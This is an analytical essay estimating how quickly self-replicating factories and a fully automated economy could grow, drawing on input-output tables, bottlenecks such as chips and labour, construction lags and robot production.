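A factory with 96% closure that can import at most 1,000 tons a year can add at most 1,000 / 0.04 = 25,000 tons a year. If it has been doubling every year (r = 0.69), exponential growth stops at about 36,000 tons, which a 100-ton seed would reach in eight and a half years. The next three doublings take 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 years. Ten years after exponential growth stops, the factory weighs about 286,000 tons, compared with the 37 million it would have reached with continued yearly doubling.

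Wear eventually stops growth. If a twentieth of the machinery wears out each year, and replacing it takes the same share of imported parts, the factory cannot grow beyond 500,000 tons, because at that size it uses all its imports to replace worn-out machinery.

Improving closure so that the missing share falls from 4% to 2% doubles the limit, but gives a factory that doubles every year only one more year of exponential growth. Doubling the supply of imports has the same effect. If the supply grows steadily, the factory's growth rate eventually falls to that of the supply. For the factory to keep doubling every year, its owner must eventually make the missing part, find a substitute or have a supplier whose output can also double every year.

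### Whether chips will be the missing part

For a factory on Earth, advanced chips are a strong candidate for this role. An engineer at a Samsung chip plant makes the case in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. A leading-edge plant costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands can make. Each machine costs about $300 million, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for one. A single batch of silicon wafers can take months to pass through the plant's thousands of process steps, and leading-edge companies have typically needed one to two years of trial runs to get enough working chips from each wafer. AI could analyse each run much faster, but it would still have to wait for the run to finish.

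The engineer estimates that output of advanced chips would grow by about 17 or 18% a year, instead of 14%, even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were available. At that rate, output would take more than four years to double. The engineer admits that this estimate is a guess. The post gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in others. The annual figure must be closer, since 65 machines a quarter would bring in nearly $20 billion, well above ASML's record quarterly sales of about $13 billion.

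Recent news about ASML supports the engineer's claim that supply is tight. In October 2026 the company warned that it couldn't keep up with demand from AI (Euronews, 2026, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*). Customers were already eager to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). But supply may be able to grow faster than the engineer expects. ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). If ASML kept growing by 30% a year and the rest of the industry grew as fast, chip output could eventually double every 2.6 years, even without robots that can replace the industry's workers. That is faster than the engineer's estimate, but much slower than doubling every year.

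Binder doubts that chips would prevent a fully automated economy from doubling every year. Replying to a reader, he argues that chip-making is a small share of the physical capital such an economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that the economy can compensate for long lead times by expanding the chip sector. He adds that he hasn't studied the question in detail and that a chip shortage might not show up in his model because it groups chip-making into a larger sector.

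Parts that make up a small share of the factory can still be a bottleneck. In the example above, imports were only 4% of the factory's mass and still stopped its exponential growth. But a small share makes it affordable to build far ahead of demand. Suppose a chip plant takes three years to build and demand doubles every year. Demand will be eight times higher when a plant started today is ready, so seven plants must be under construction for every one operating. If the working plants make up 2% of the economy's capital, the unfinished ones add at most another 14%. A rapidly growing economy could probably bear that cost.

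The harder part is getting companies to commit so early. Chipmakers, ASML and ASML's suppliers would all have to order eight times their present capacity years before anyone needed it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that lead times will lengthen as projects grow, and that investors will prefer to expand computing in smaller stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before continuing. A government that put growth ahead of returns could skip the pauses, but it couldn't easily turn car plants into chip plants. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* lists specialised hardware as a meaningful obstacle to redeploying resources.

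Some of the factory's chips could be older kinds. Motors, sensors and machine tools don't need the finest circuits, so manufacturers can make their controllers without EUV machines. The AI systems in charge benefit most from advanced chips, but even they could run on older ones if the owner accepted larger computers and higher electricity bills. How many chips they need depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder assumes it takes about as much as a human brain performs. He accepts that if AI needed a thousand times more, the cost could slow growth considerably, though he expects the cost would soon fall.

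The owner of a small seed also has more time before chips run short. Suppose the factory starts by using a thousandth of the world's output of advanced chips and doubles every year, while world output grows by 30% a year. The factory will need more chips than the world produces after 16 years. If it starts with a tenth of world output, this will take a little over five years. Both figures assume that chipmakers are willing to sell and that the owner can outbid everyone else. ASML alone could stop much of this growth by refusing to supply new chipmaking machines, for as long as nobody else can make them.

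A chip shortage would end if robots could take over the whole supply chain. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes robots that mine the raw materials, build chip factories and run them. The chips would go into better AI, which would design better robots. Nobody has such robots yet. ASML already plans to expand quickly, so a chip shortage seems more likely to delay rapid growth by several years than to prevent it. The delay would probably be longest for someone who tried to automate a whole economy at once.

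### Workers as an outside supply

Human labour limits growth in the same way. People on Earth would at first operate Metzger and colleagues' lunar robots by remote control, which the team recognises would take a growing and expensive workforce. Freitas and Merkle count a factory as self-replicating even if people control it, provided it makes all of its own structure. This definition is reasonable, but the supply of operators still limits growth, and national workforces grow by a few per cent a year at most.

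Suppose machines replace 90% of the human hours needed to build and run factories. The same number of workers can then support ten times as many factories, which allows 3.3 doublings. Replacing 99% of the hours allows 6.6 doublings, and replacing 99.9% allows ten. Each further doubling requires the owner to automate half of the remaining human work per factory. That work is likely to be what earlier attempts at automation failed to handle, such as unusual repairs, awkward installations and faults that nobody has seen before.

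### Weak links

Economists have modelled this effect for whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that can only partly replace one another. In its simplest form, their model gives total output as

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Yᵢ is the output of task i. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If all tasks but one had infinite output, total output would only equal the output of the remaining task. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links, and they set σ at 0.3.

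If tasks that account for a share s of the economy suddenly become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti apply this to all the work that people could do remotely at a computer, which they put at about a third of GDP. With infinite productivity in that work, output rises by only 18% if the displaced workers stay idle. Even if all of them moved into the remaining human jobs, the gain would still be just under 50% on the same assumptions.

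Jones and Tonetti then simulate how automation might spread. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate typical of American business since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. In the version based on the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060, which is physically impossible.

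The exact dates deserve little weight. Jones and Tonetti call their results preliminary, and they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks American industry had automated and when, a method they describe as heroic. The general mechanism depends less on these details, since it requires only that tasks are hard to substitute for one another and that people still do some of them.

Full automation removes that last condition. Binder assumes that machines do all the work, so his model has no human weak links. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth on that assumption. They disagree mainly about whether and how soon machines will take over the last tasks. Chips, power plants or other products whose output is slow to expand could still hold back a fully automated economy, but it could at least build more of them.

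A self-replicating factory may not need the whole economy to be automated. It mainly needs machines that can handle mining, construction, manufacturing and maintenance. Jones and Tonetti expect people to remain necessary for several decades in tasks such as comforting a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. These tasks could limit GDP growth, but nobody needs them to make a machine tool. Another of their examples, rewiring a renovated building, is much more relevant because the factory has to build and repair its own plant. A country with machines that can do this industrial work could multiply its output of steel or weapons many times over while its GDP grew much more slowly.

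### How far factories run without people

Factory owners have been trying for decades to remove people from production. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese government study from the 1970s that aimed to replace about 750 workers with a crew of ten. Fanuc expected that even its robot-making plant of 1980 would need 100 supervisors in the first year.

Advanced chip plants follow the same pattern today. The Samsung engineer says they are fully automated except for equipment maintenance and repair, and therefore expects humanoid robots to add very little to output, perhaps less than 1%. That may be true of an existing plant with enough technicians, but an owner who wants to double the number of plants every year must also double the number of people who build and repair them. The engineer cites a forecast that 39% of technician jobs in American chip plants may be vacant by 2030. Training takes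 between eight weeks and two years, so it could fill a shortage of that size but not supply a workforce that doubles every year.

Construction and repair vary too much from job to job for fixed automation, so they call for more adaptable robots. The latest of these can do useful work in a factory. *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind's November 2026 announcement of the model, reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If that figure applies to each operation, the robot would complete 50 operations in a row without a failure only 13% of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do much better, but an unattended factory would need such recovery to work nearly every time. Finding out why a machine has stopped is also harder than picking and packing parts.

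General-purpose AI models can now control robots as well. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This gives some hope that general AI will be able to do physical work without special training for each job. But these tasks were simulated, and a real maintenance robot that failed four times in ten would create more work than it saved.

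Robots can therefore already do some of the work in a self-replicating factory, mostly the repetitive tasks. The highest growth rates depend on robots also building and repairing machinery without human help, and no one has yet shown that they can.

### Organisations that change slowly

Even reliable robots don't affect growth until somebody puts them to work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They still call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they also see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

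Much of the work around a new factory is open-ended, such as choosing a site, negotiating with neighbours and suppliers, obtaining permits and a grid connection, and satisfying insurers and safety inspectors. Robots that build faster do little to speed this up. If these steps take two years, a factory that could copy itself in one year will take three, unless the owner begins the paperwork early or gets approval for many copies at once.

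Such delays would matter most in a market economy where thousands of firms each decide when to automate and many outsiders can object. A government that controls a large site would be delayed less, because one decision could cover the first factory and all its copies. Governments have also often suspended their own rules in wartime. A state that reorganised quickly could therefore outgrow a rival with better robots, if it could still get the chips.

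## How fast today's industry could reproduce itself

Existing industry provides firmer evidence about replication time than unbuilt designs do. Every kind of plant it needs is already running somewhere, and governments publish figures on what each industry buys and owns. We can use these figures to estimate how fast industry as a whole could copy itself if machines did all the work people now do.

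Industry grows slowly today mainly because new factories need workers. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody would be free to staff them. If industry could also manufacture its workers, it could put most of its output into new factories and equipment.

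### From purchases to a growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s to study how industries depend on one another. Officials ask businesses what they buy and from whom, then combine the answers in a table. For example, the entries for aluminium smelting give the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could return to war production.

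Calculating a growth rate takes three tables, each with a column for every industry and a row for every product:

- A gives the materials and services that each industry uses up in making one unit of its product.
- B gives the equipment and buildings that it must already have in order to make one unit a year.
- D gives the amount of that equipment and those buildings that wears out each year.

Let x be the list of all the industries' yearly outputs. If every industry expands at the same rate g, and households consume nothing, then

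x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Output replaces the materials that industry uses up (Ax) and the capital that wears out (Dx), and provides the new capital that growth requires (gBx). If all the industries depend on one another, only one value of g satisfies this equation without making any industry's output negative. That value is the maximum growth rate, the fastest the economy can keep expanding. It is also called the von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, who developed the theory and also designed the self-reproducing automaton. The calculation excludes industries whose products no factory needs, such as toys.

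### An economy with two products

Suppose an economy makes only machines and power plants. To make one machine a year, it needs a stock of 1 machine and 0.5 power plants. To make one power plant a year, it needs a stock of 2 machines. Assume for now that nothing wears out and production uses up no materials.

If the economy makes m machines and p power plants a year, it needs a stock of m + 2p machines and 0.5m power plants. For both stocks to grow at the rate g,

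m = g(m + 2p) and p = 0.5gm.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1 = g + g², so

g = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618 a year.

The economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.618 = 1.12 years, or about 13 months, and makes 0.31 power plants for every machine. As a check, making 100 machines and 31 power plants a year requires 162 machines and 50 power plants, so annual output is 62% of the existing stock of each.

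An economy that starts with spare power plants can grow faster for a while. One with 100 machines and 100 power plants has twice as many power plants as it can use, so all its machines can make more machines, and their number doubles in about eight months. By then all the power plants are in use, and some machines have to start building more power plants.

Wear lowers the maximum rate. If 10% of the machines and 4% of the power plants wear out each year, the condition becomes

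1 = (g + 0.10)(g + 1.04),

which gives g = 0.535 and a doubling time of about 15.5 months. If making each machine also uses up a fifth of a machine's worth of parts, the left-hand side falls from 1 to 0.8, and the doubling time rises to 19 months. With hundreds of industries the principle is the same, but it takes a computer to solve the equations.

### Binder's calculation for the United States

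Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the US economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used the official tables for 2017, the latest available, to distinguish 398 industries, and separate records of about 60 types of asset to determine what each industry's capital consists of. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year, and structures 2 to 4%. He added roads, water systems and public power companies, which private industry needs but doesn't own. This raised the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

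Binder assumes that AI and robots do all the work and that technology otherwise stays the same. He prices a humanoid robot's body at $30,000. A robot that works day and night replaces about four full-time employees, so at $30 an hour for labour it pays for itself in six weeks. For computing, he uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that about 10¹⁵ operations per second would match a human brain. On that basis, one server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 employees. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

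The result also depends on how many hours a week plants run. Binder considers four cases, mostly based on a Census Bureau survey of factories. The table shows the maximum annual growth rate as he adds one cost after another.

| How hard plants run | Free labour | Adding robots and computing | Adding costlier ore and energy | Adding construction lags | Final doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
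| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 18 months |
| At full output on existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 15 months |
| Round the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Every hour of every week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 9 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. His headline range for growth is therefore 0.59 to 0.95 a year, a doubling time of 14 to 9 months, before subtracting any consumption.

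The faster end of this range is much less certain. It requires plants that never stop for maintenance, cooling or tool changes. The factory survey doesn't cover construction, so Binder uses the construction industry's average working week of 40 hours. Going from 40 hours to 168 implies that the same cranes and excavators do about four times as much work. He also assumes that equipment wears out at the same yearly rate however much it is used. If wear rose in proportion to output, his free-labour growth rate would fall by about 0.09 in the last row, but by only 0.025 in the row above it.

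The cost of replacing workers is another weak point. When Binder makes robot bodies ten times more expensive and assumes that AI needs ten times as much computing, growth in the third row falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rises from 10.5 months to 18, before he adds costlier ore or construction lags. That is a large effect, though Binder's later essay says a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly. A tenfold error is realistic, since Carlsmith's plausible range for computing spans a factor of 10,000. The price of robots is less worrying. Robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but makers build them in small numbers from parts much like those in a car, and the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

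Other rich countries give similar results. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them with a coarser set of 45 industries. Growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable. The United States rate on this basis is 0.54, equal to the average. He could not find reliable figures for China but expects somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

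All of this assumes full automation. Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is, as one reader objected when introducing a repost of Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder. Tasks that still needed people would slow growth, as Jones and Tonetti argue, but Binder thinks this could take a while to matter. If people still had to do one task in twenty, and displaced workers could quickly learn those jobs, production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That would take about five years at 14 months per doubling.

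### Waiting for new plants to open

Construction lags matter because the materials in a half-built plant produce nothing. Suppose each unit of capital produces k units of new capital a year, but new capital starts work only after a delay τ. What the economy adds to its working capital K today is what it produced τ years ago:

dK/dt = k × K(t − τ).

If capital grows steadily, K(t) = K₀e^(rt). Putting this into both sides gives

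re^(rt) = ke^(r(t − τ)),

and dividing by e^(rt) leaves

r = ke^(−rτ).

The growth rate r appears on both sides because a given delay reduces growth more when growth is faster. The equation can be solved by guessing r, calculating the right-hand side, and adjusting the guess until both sides agree. An economy that would double every six months without a lag has k = 1.39 per year. With a six-month lag, r falls to 0.89 per year, and the doubling time rises to about nine months.

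| Doubling time without a lag | With a 6-month lag | With a 12-month lag | With a 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 16.5 months |
| 12 months | 16 months | 19 months | 24 months |

Lags also reduce the benefit of better machines. Without a lag, making capital four times as productive cuts the doubling time from 12 months to 3. With a two-year lag, the same improvement only halves it, from 24 months to 12. An owner who already has productive machines may therefore gain more by building them faster than by improving them.

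The lag is shorter than the time it takes to build a plant. Builders pour the first concrete months before the last machines arrive, so the average lag for each unit of capital is about half the construction time. Binder's main estimate uses an average lag of six months for structures, which corresponds to a building time of about a year, and one month for equipment.

That is optimistic by current standards but not absurd. Binder notes that most factories take one to two years to build, and that Tesla's in Shanghai took 168 days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives ten months for the same factory, so the two figures may use different starting points or stages of completion. Binder thinks robot crews could finish a plant in three to six months.

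His result doesn't depend on that. In the round-the-clock case, before he adds costlier ore and energy, growth falls from 0.66 a year with a six-month structure lag to 0.48 with a two-year lag, which implies building times of about four years. The doubling time rises from about 13 months to 17. Long building times would therefore slow growth considerably but not prevent it, at least for an owner willing to start many plants at once.

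Binder later gave each industry its own lag, including time to test new plants and transport goods, but this made little difference to the total. His fast case, however, leaves out all the time regulators take and uses the shortest building times anyone has demonstrated.

### Changing how industry makes things

Binder's first calculation keeps the production methods of 2017, which suit an economy with expensive labour and cheap borrowing. He has since estimated how much faster industry could grow using existing technology but methods better suited to robots. He starts from a growth rate of 0.68 a year, which assumes that plants run round the clock and can be built quickly.

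The simplest change is to remove everything that exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. This raises growth to 0.88 a year, a doubling time of about nine and a half months. Binder is most confident in this step, and it seems the safest, because a factory without employees doesn't need offices for them. Some details are rough, such as his guess that vehicles and factory buildings would cost 10% less if they didn't have to accommodate people.

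Shorter-lived equipment could speed growth further. The yearly cost of a building is roughly its price multiplied by the interest rate plus the rate of wear. Suppose one building costs $100 and lasts 30 years, and another costs $70 and lasts 10. At 5% interest, the first costs about $8 a year and the second $10.50. If capital can earn 80% a year elsewhere, the first costs about $83 a year and the second $63. A rapidly growing economy would therefore put up less durable buildings and replace them more often.

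Of the changes, this one has the weakest support. It is hard to say how flimsy capital goods could be. Foundations must bear a load and cables must carry a current, whatever the interest rate. Binder based his upper estimate on the AI model Claude's estimates of how much cheaper each kind of capital could become. No measurements support these figures, and he doubts that industry could achieve all of the savings.

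Two other changes are also uncertain. Binder assumes that AI could bring average plants closer to the standard of the best ones, and that industry would use more labour and fewer machines if labour became very cheap. He puts the cost of robot labour at about 8% of current wages, but the evidence on how firms substitute labour for machines comes from small changes in wages, far short of a 92% fall. With all four changes, growth reaches 1.28 a year in his middle case and 1.41 with Claude's estimates, so industry would double in about six months.

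Older production methods provide another way to estimate the effect of cheap labour. American industry has replaced workers with machinery for decades, and Binder finds that this has more than halved its free-labour growth rate since 1947. A 1947 steel mill needed far more workers per ton of steel but less capital, so it may be the better mill to copy if robots are cheap. Binder's model therefore uses the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for each of 97 products that he considered comparable across at least some of those years.

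If he includes only products he can compare directly in physical units, such as tons or kilowatt-hours, and excludes offices, growth is 1.12 a year. With all 97 products, better management and shorter-lived equipment, it reaches 1.69 to 1.84, or a doubling time of four and a half to five months. The second result is less trustworthy. Many of the additional products have changed since the older tables, so a cheaper method may have made a worse product. Choosing the lowest cost from several years also tends to select figures that are too low by mistake. Some of the old plants were presumably cheaper because they had fewer pollution controls.

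Binder's overall range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or doubling in roughly four to eight months. The slower end needs little more than removing offices and a few older methods, whereas the faster end requires nearly everything to work. The range is not directly comparable with his earlier 9 to 14 months, which includes the effect of costlier ore and energy, because he didn't recalculate that effect for the new methods.

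### Rougher routes to a similar answer

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had already arrived at about one year in Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, using rougher arithmetic based on totals for US manufacturing. Totals for the whole economy give a similar answer. US output in 2017 was about $19.5 trillion, and Binder's capital stock is $34 trillion, so each dollar of capital produced about 57 cents a year. If about 6 cents of that replaced worn-out capital and the rest went into new capital, the capital stock would grow at a rate of about 0.51 a year and double in 16 months. Binder's equivalent growth rate, with free labour and plants running as they do now, is 0.61. His is probably higher because a growing economy can leave out housing, shops and other things that tie up capital without helping to make more of it.

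MacAskill and Moorhouse make two other quick estimates. In the first, an automated factory could build a copy of itself in two years at full capacity, but only three-quarters of its capacity is used for this. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, so it doubles about every two and a half years. This is slower than Binder's estimate mainly because each generation is started only after the last one is finished, and a quarter of the capacity goes to other uses.

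The second estimate uses the price of robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a $100,000 robot does the work of five employees who earn $50,000 each, and costs $25,000 a year to run. It pays for itself in just over five months, so reinvesting the proceeds would double the number of robots in less than half a year. But this rate applies only while the rest of industry can supply enough parts and customers. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output. Although his robots pay for themselves in six weeks, the economy takes about a year to double because it also has to build steelworks and power stations.

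Binder lists several other estimates of roughly a year, including one by Trammell and Korinek. Their agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because they all assume full automation and most amount to comparing the output of existing capital with the cost of replacing it. If that comparison is misleading, they are probably all wrong in the same direction.

### Whether the same methods work at a larger scale

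The equation for the maximum growth rate assumes that doubling every input doubles the output. This is reasonable for a single factory, since the owner can build a second one to the same plans. The assumption is safer for growth by copying than for growth by building ever larger plants. Costs may even fall as production grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the price of solar panels has dropped by about 20% with each doubling of the total number made. If the cost of robots fell at the same rate, it would drop by about 97.5% as cumulative production rose 100,000-fold.

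A whole economy is harder to copy, because it also uses things that no factory makes. Factories already occupy the best harbours and river sites, and many of the places with good rail links. Later plants may need longer roads or more expensive cooling. Ore quality also declines, although Binder finds that this has little effect on growth for most metals.

The mix of products would also change far more than it ever has in the data. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, primary metals rise from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction makes up nearly a fifth of output. Even without growing overall, the economy would have to make about sixteen times as much machinery as it does now, at today's prices. Leontief's tables succeeded with steel over five years of much more ordinary change. That gives some support for using them a few years ahead, but very little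 for applying them to an economy that is many times larger and consists mostly of heavy industry.

A less obvious problem is that Binder measures each industry's capital by its official net value, which falls as equipment ages. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and works equally well for 20 years before it fails. In a factory with machines of all ages, the average one has a net value of about $50,000. By this measure, $50,000 of capital provides one working machine, but a new one costs twice as much. This matters little in a slow-growing economy, but it does matter in one that doubles every year, because nearly all its machines are new.

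If all capital behaved like this, the rough growth estimate from national totals would fall from 0.51 to about 0.29 a year, even with no old machines to replace, and the doubling time would rise from 16 months to nearly two and a half years. If machines instead lose output as fast as they lose value, the official figures need no correction. Real equipment is probably somewhere in between, so the correction could slow growth as much as a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would. This is a good reason to treat a doubling time of one year as optimistic for 2017 methods, though better methods might make up the difference.

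### Dollars in place of steel and machines

The tables record dollars, but the number of machines a factory needs doesn't depend on their price. Prices alone don't distort the calculated growth rate. In the two-product economy, suppose a machine costs $1 million and a power plant $4 million. Producing $1 of machines a year then takes $1 of machines and $2 of power plants, and producing $1 of power plants a year takes 50 cents of machines. With these numbers, the equations again reduce to 1 = g + g², so the growth rate is still 0.618.

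This works because every machine in the example is the same. Real tables put different products in the same row, so a dollar spent on one kind of machinery counts the same as a dollar spent on another, even if no factory could switch between making them. Binder considers the tables detailed enough to follow physical quantities closely, which is convincing for electricity or aluminium but less so for machinery and electronics. His capital data are coarser still. They divide the economy into only about 70 groups, so a maker of machine tools and a maker of farm tractors appear to need the same capital per dollar of output.

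Coarse data can bias the result in either direction. Binder's international comparison gives a US figure of 0.54 instead of 0.61. He attributes the difference to the comparison's use of only 45 industries, although it also uses different data on capital. This suggests that more detail would tend to raise the calculated growth rate. But coarse data can also hide a shortage of a small but essential component, such as advanced chips, which makes the calculated rate too high.

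Imports create a similar difficulty. Binder treats the United States as a closed economy, in effect assuming that it makes everything it uses by American methods. But it imports many machines and materials, including ASML's lithography machines. His growth rate therefore fits the whole industrial world, or a bloc with most of the world's industries, better than it fits one country acting alone. A country that wanted to grow this fast without its trading partners would first have to build the industries it lacks. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that, even with those industries, the US economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to start growing at the maximum rate immediately.

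## The first doublings, from a small seed or from today's economy

A factory designed to copy itself can grow at full speed from its first day because it already has the right machines in the right proportions, though it starts very small. An existing economy is huge, but most of it makes things that no factory needs, so it has to build up its heavy industry before it can grow quickly.

### From 100 tons to world scale

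A stock of machinery with mass m that doubles every T years reaches mass M after

T × log₂(M / m) years.

One possible target for a seed is the mass of everything people have built and still use. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) estimates this at about 1.1 trillion tons in 2020. A 100-ton seed would need about 33 doublings to match it, which would take 33 years at one doubling a year but less than three years at one a month. The existing stock has been doubling about every 20 years. If that continues, a seed that doubles yearly would need nearly two more years to catch up.

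Most of this mass is concrete and gravel, so it is a poor measure of industrial strength. *Delineating the technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that buildings make up about half of it and transport infrastructure a third, while manufacturing machinery is only about 2 billion tons. The true figure for machinery could be three times as large or a third as large, but that would change the answer by only 1.6 doublings.

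| Starting stock | Doublings to reach 2 billion tons | Time at one doubling a year | Time at one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tons | 24 | 24 years | 2 years |
| 1 million tons | 11 | 11 years | 11 months |
| 20 million tons (1% of the world total) | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 7 months |
| 200 million tons (10%) | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 3 months |

A large starting stock of machines can therefore make up for slow doubling. An owner who starts with 1% of the world's manufacturing machinery and doubles it every year reaches the world total in under seven years, while someone who starts with a 100-ton seed and doubles it every four months takes eight years.

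However, this comparison overstates the large owner's advantage, because much existing machinery, such as bottling lines and looms, can't help to make more machinery.

### Growing a new economy inside the old one

Binder has modelled how an existing economy might make the change. In the simplest version, investors divert a share f of the economy's yearly output Y into a new, fully automated sector. This sector reinvests everything it makes and so grows at the maximum growth rate g. Its capital K follows

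dK/dt = gK + fY,

which gives

K(t) = (fY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If it takes v dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, this happens when K = vY, or after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/f) years.

The United States puts about 13% of its output into physical capital such as equipment, buildings and housing. If investors diverted all of that to the automated sector, total output would double in about five years, compared with about twelve if they diverted only 0.1% of output. For example, with g = 0.6 and v = 3, the formula gives 4.5 and 12.5 years. Cutting investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only about eight years, because the automated sector can make up the difference by doubling seven more times.

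The growth rate matters much more. With g = 0.3, the same two cases take about 7 and 23 years.

In 2017, 0.1% of US output was about $20 billion, which a single large company could spend each year. Buying machinery every year is a much faster way to start than growing from a 100-ton seed, because the purchases replace many of the earliest doublings. But the formula assumes that money can always buy the right machines, and at first too few would be for sale.

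### Why the first doubling takes longest

Binder also modelled the transition industry by industry to include such shortages, using a version of the US tables with 71 sectors. In this model, a planner decides at each moment which industries to expand and which to leave idle, but must let people go on consuming as much as they do now.

The planner's final goal hardly affects the result. According to the turnpike theorem, the quickest way to produce a lot of anything in the distant future, whether electricity or shoes, is to move first to the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to the desired product only near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long journey saves time by detouring to a faster motorway.

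Binder measures progress mainly by the output of utilities, because everything else needs energy and because utilities expand more slowly than the other industries essential to growth. The table includes the cost of robots and computing but assumes that new plants start work immediately.

| Energy output reaches | If plants run as they do now | If plants run round the clock, with normal downtime |
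|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times today's | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times today's | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The first doubling is slow because the United States makes too little machinery and metal. Both industries can double within months because they start so small, but they must double several times before they can equip large numbers of new power stations.

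In the two-product economy from the previous section, one machine can make either another machine or half a power plant in a year. Suppose the economy has 100 power plants but only 20 machines, and wants 200 power plants. If all the machines build power plants from the start, they finish 10 a year and need ten years. If they first make more machines for 2.3 years, their number grows tenfold to 200. These then build the other 100 power plants in one year, so doubling the power plants takes 3.3 years. The next doubling takes only 1.7 years, because the economy starts with 200 machines.

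Real plants take time to build, which delays every stage. Binder considers an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic, which lengthens the first doubling in the round-the-clock case from 2.4 years to about four. The second doubling takes slightly less than half as long as the first.

Even four years may be too short, because it requires every plant to run through nights and weekends from the beginning, when there are hardly any robots to staff them. People could work some of the extra shifts, and Binder thinks the boom might well draw more of them into factories at first. But if plants kept their present hours, and a half-year delay added as much time as in the faster case, the first doubling would take about six years.

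The model gives today's economy fully capable robots immediately. By the time such robots exist, companies may already have built many of the machine works and power stations that faster growth needs, which would speed up the first doublings. But investors may hesitate and the first automated building crews may be slow, which would delay them.

Converting existing buildings and equipment would save little time. Americans own about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but much of this is housing, shops and hospitals, which people are still using and would make poor factories. In the model, tearing down whatever could be spared speeds up the first doubling by a few months at most, even if builders recover nearly all of its value.

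### Whether anyone could make the robots

In the round-the-clock case, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions after eight. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from Epoch AI, provides a check on the early growth. It estimates, without using input-output tables, how many robots existing factories and suppliers could make.

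| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
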